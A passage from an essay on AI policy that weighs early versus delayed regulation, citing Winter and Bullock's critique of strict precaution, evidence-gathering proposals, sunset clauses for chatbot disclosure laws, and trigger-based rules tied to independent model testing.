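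Kelsey acted early on weak evidence, but the delay she imposed was a mild measure. The manufacturer could have ended it by supplying good data, and patients had other sedatives. Early action is harder to defend when a rule is expensive, hard to reverse or aimed at a danger nobody understands yet. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of a 1992 American home audio recording law that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. They also argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels.

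For this reason, Winter and Bullock reject the strictest version of the precautionary principle, which would ban any risky activity until its developer proved it safe. Some philosophers defend strict precaution when the risk is extinction, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so there may be infinite stakes on both sides. They find the European Union's version more reasonable because it weighs the downsides of acting against those of doing nothing.

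Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare now and regulate later if necessary. To prepare, governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for testing and hire experts. Most of this would burden companies very little. They calculate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They argue that a well-informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency. The improvised June order, two months after they published, supports this.

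*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly calls for policy that generates evidence, including about models that companies use only internally. It also discusses legal protection for outside researchers who study AI systems. Laws can also generate evidence about their own effects. Frazier criticises proposals in Utah and Washington State that would make companion chatbots remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them. Frazier wants such laws to fund research into their effects and to expire unless legislators renew them.

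Preparation has its own risks. Mill thought the power to prevent crime was much easier to abuse than the power to punish it, because officials can describe almost any freedom as an opportunity for wrongdoing. A regulator with detailed knowledge of every laboratory could use it to favour friends or punish critics. Preparation also achieves nothing if officials see a danger but wait for the first disaster before acting. If a model's weights are open, millions of people may have downloaded it by then.

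A state can deal with delay by deciding in advance what would trigger action. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. An AI rule might require a developer to delay publishing a model's weights if independent testers find that the model can complete a full attack on a company network without help. The delay would last until the makers of common software have had 60 days to make repairs.

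A trigger works only if the tests keep up with the models. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a new system and how long it takes to check one. If a laboratory builds a model every four months and outsiders need six months to examine it, the laboratory will always have built the next model before they finish. The state could then pay for faster testing or make the laboratory wait. It could see that one of these was necessary without knowing how dangerous the next model was.
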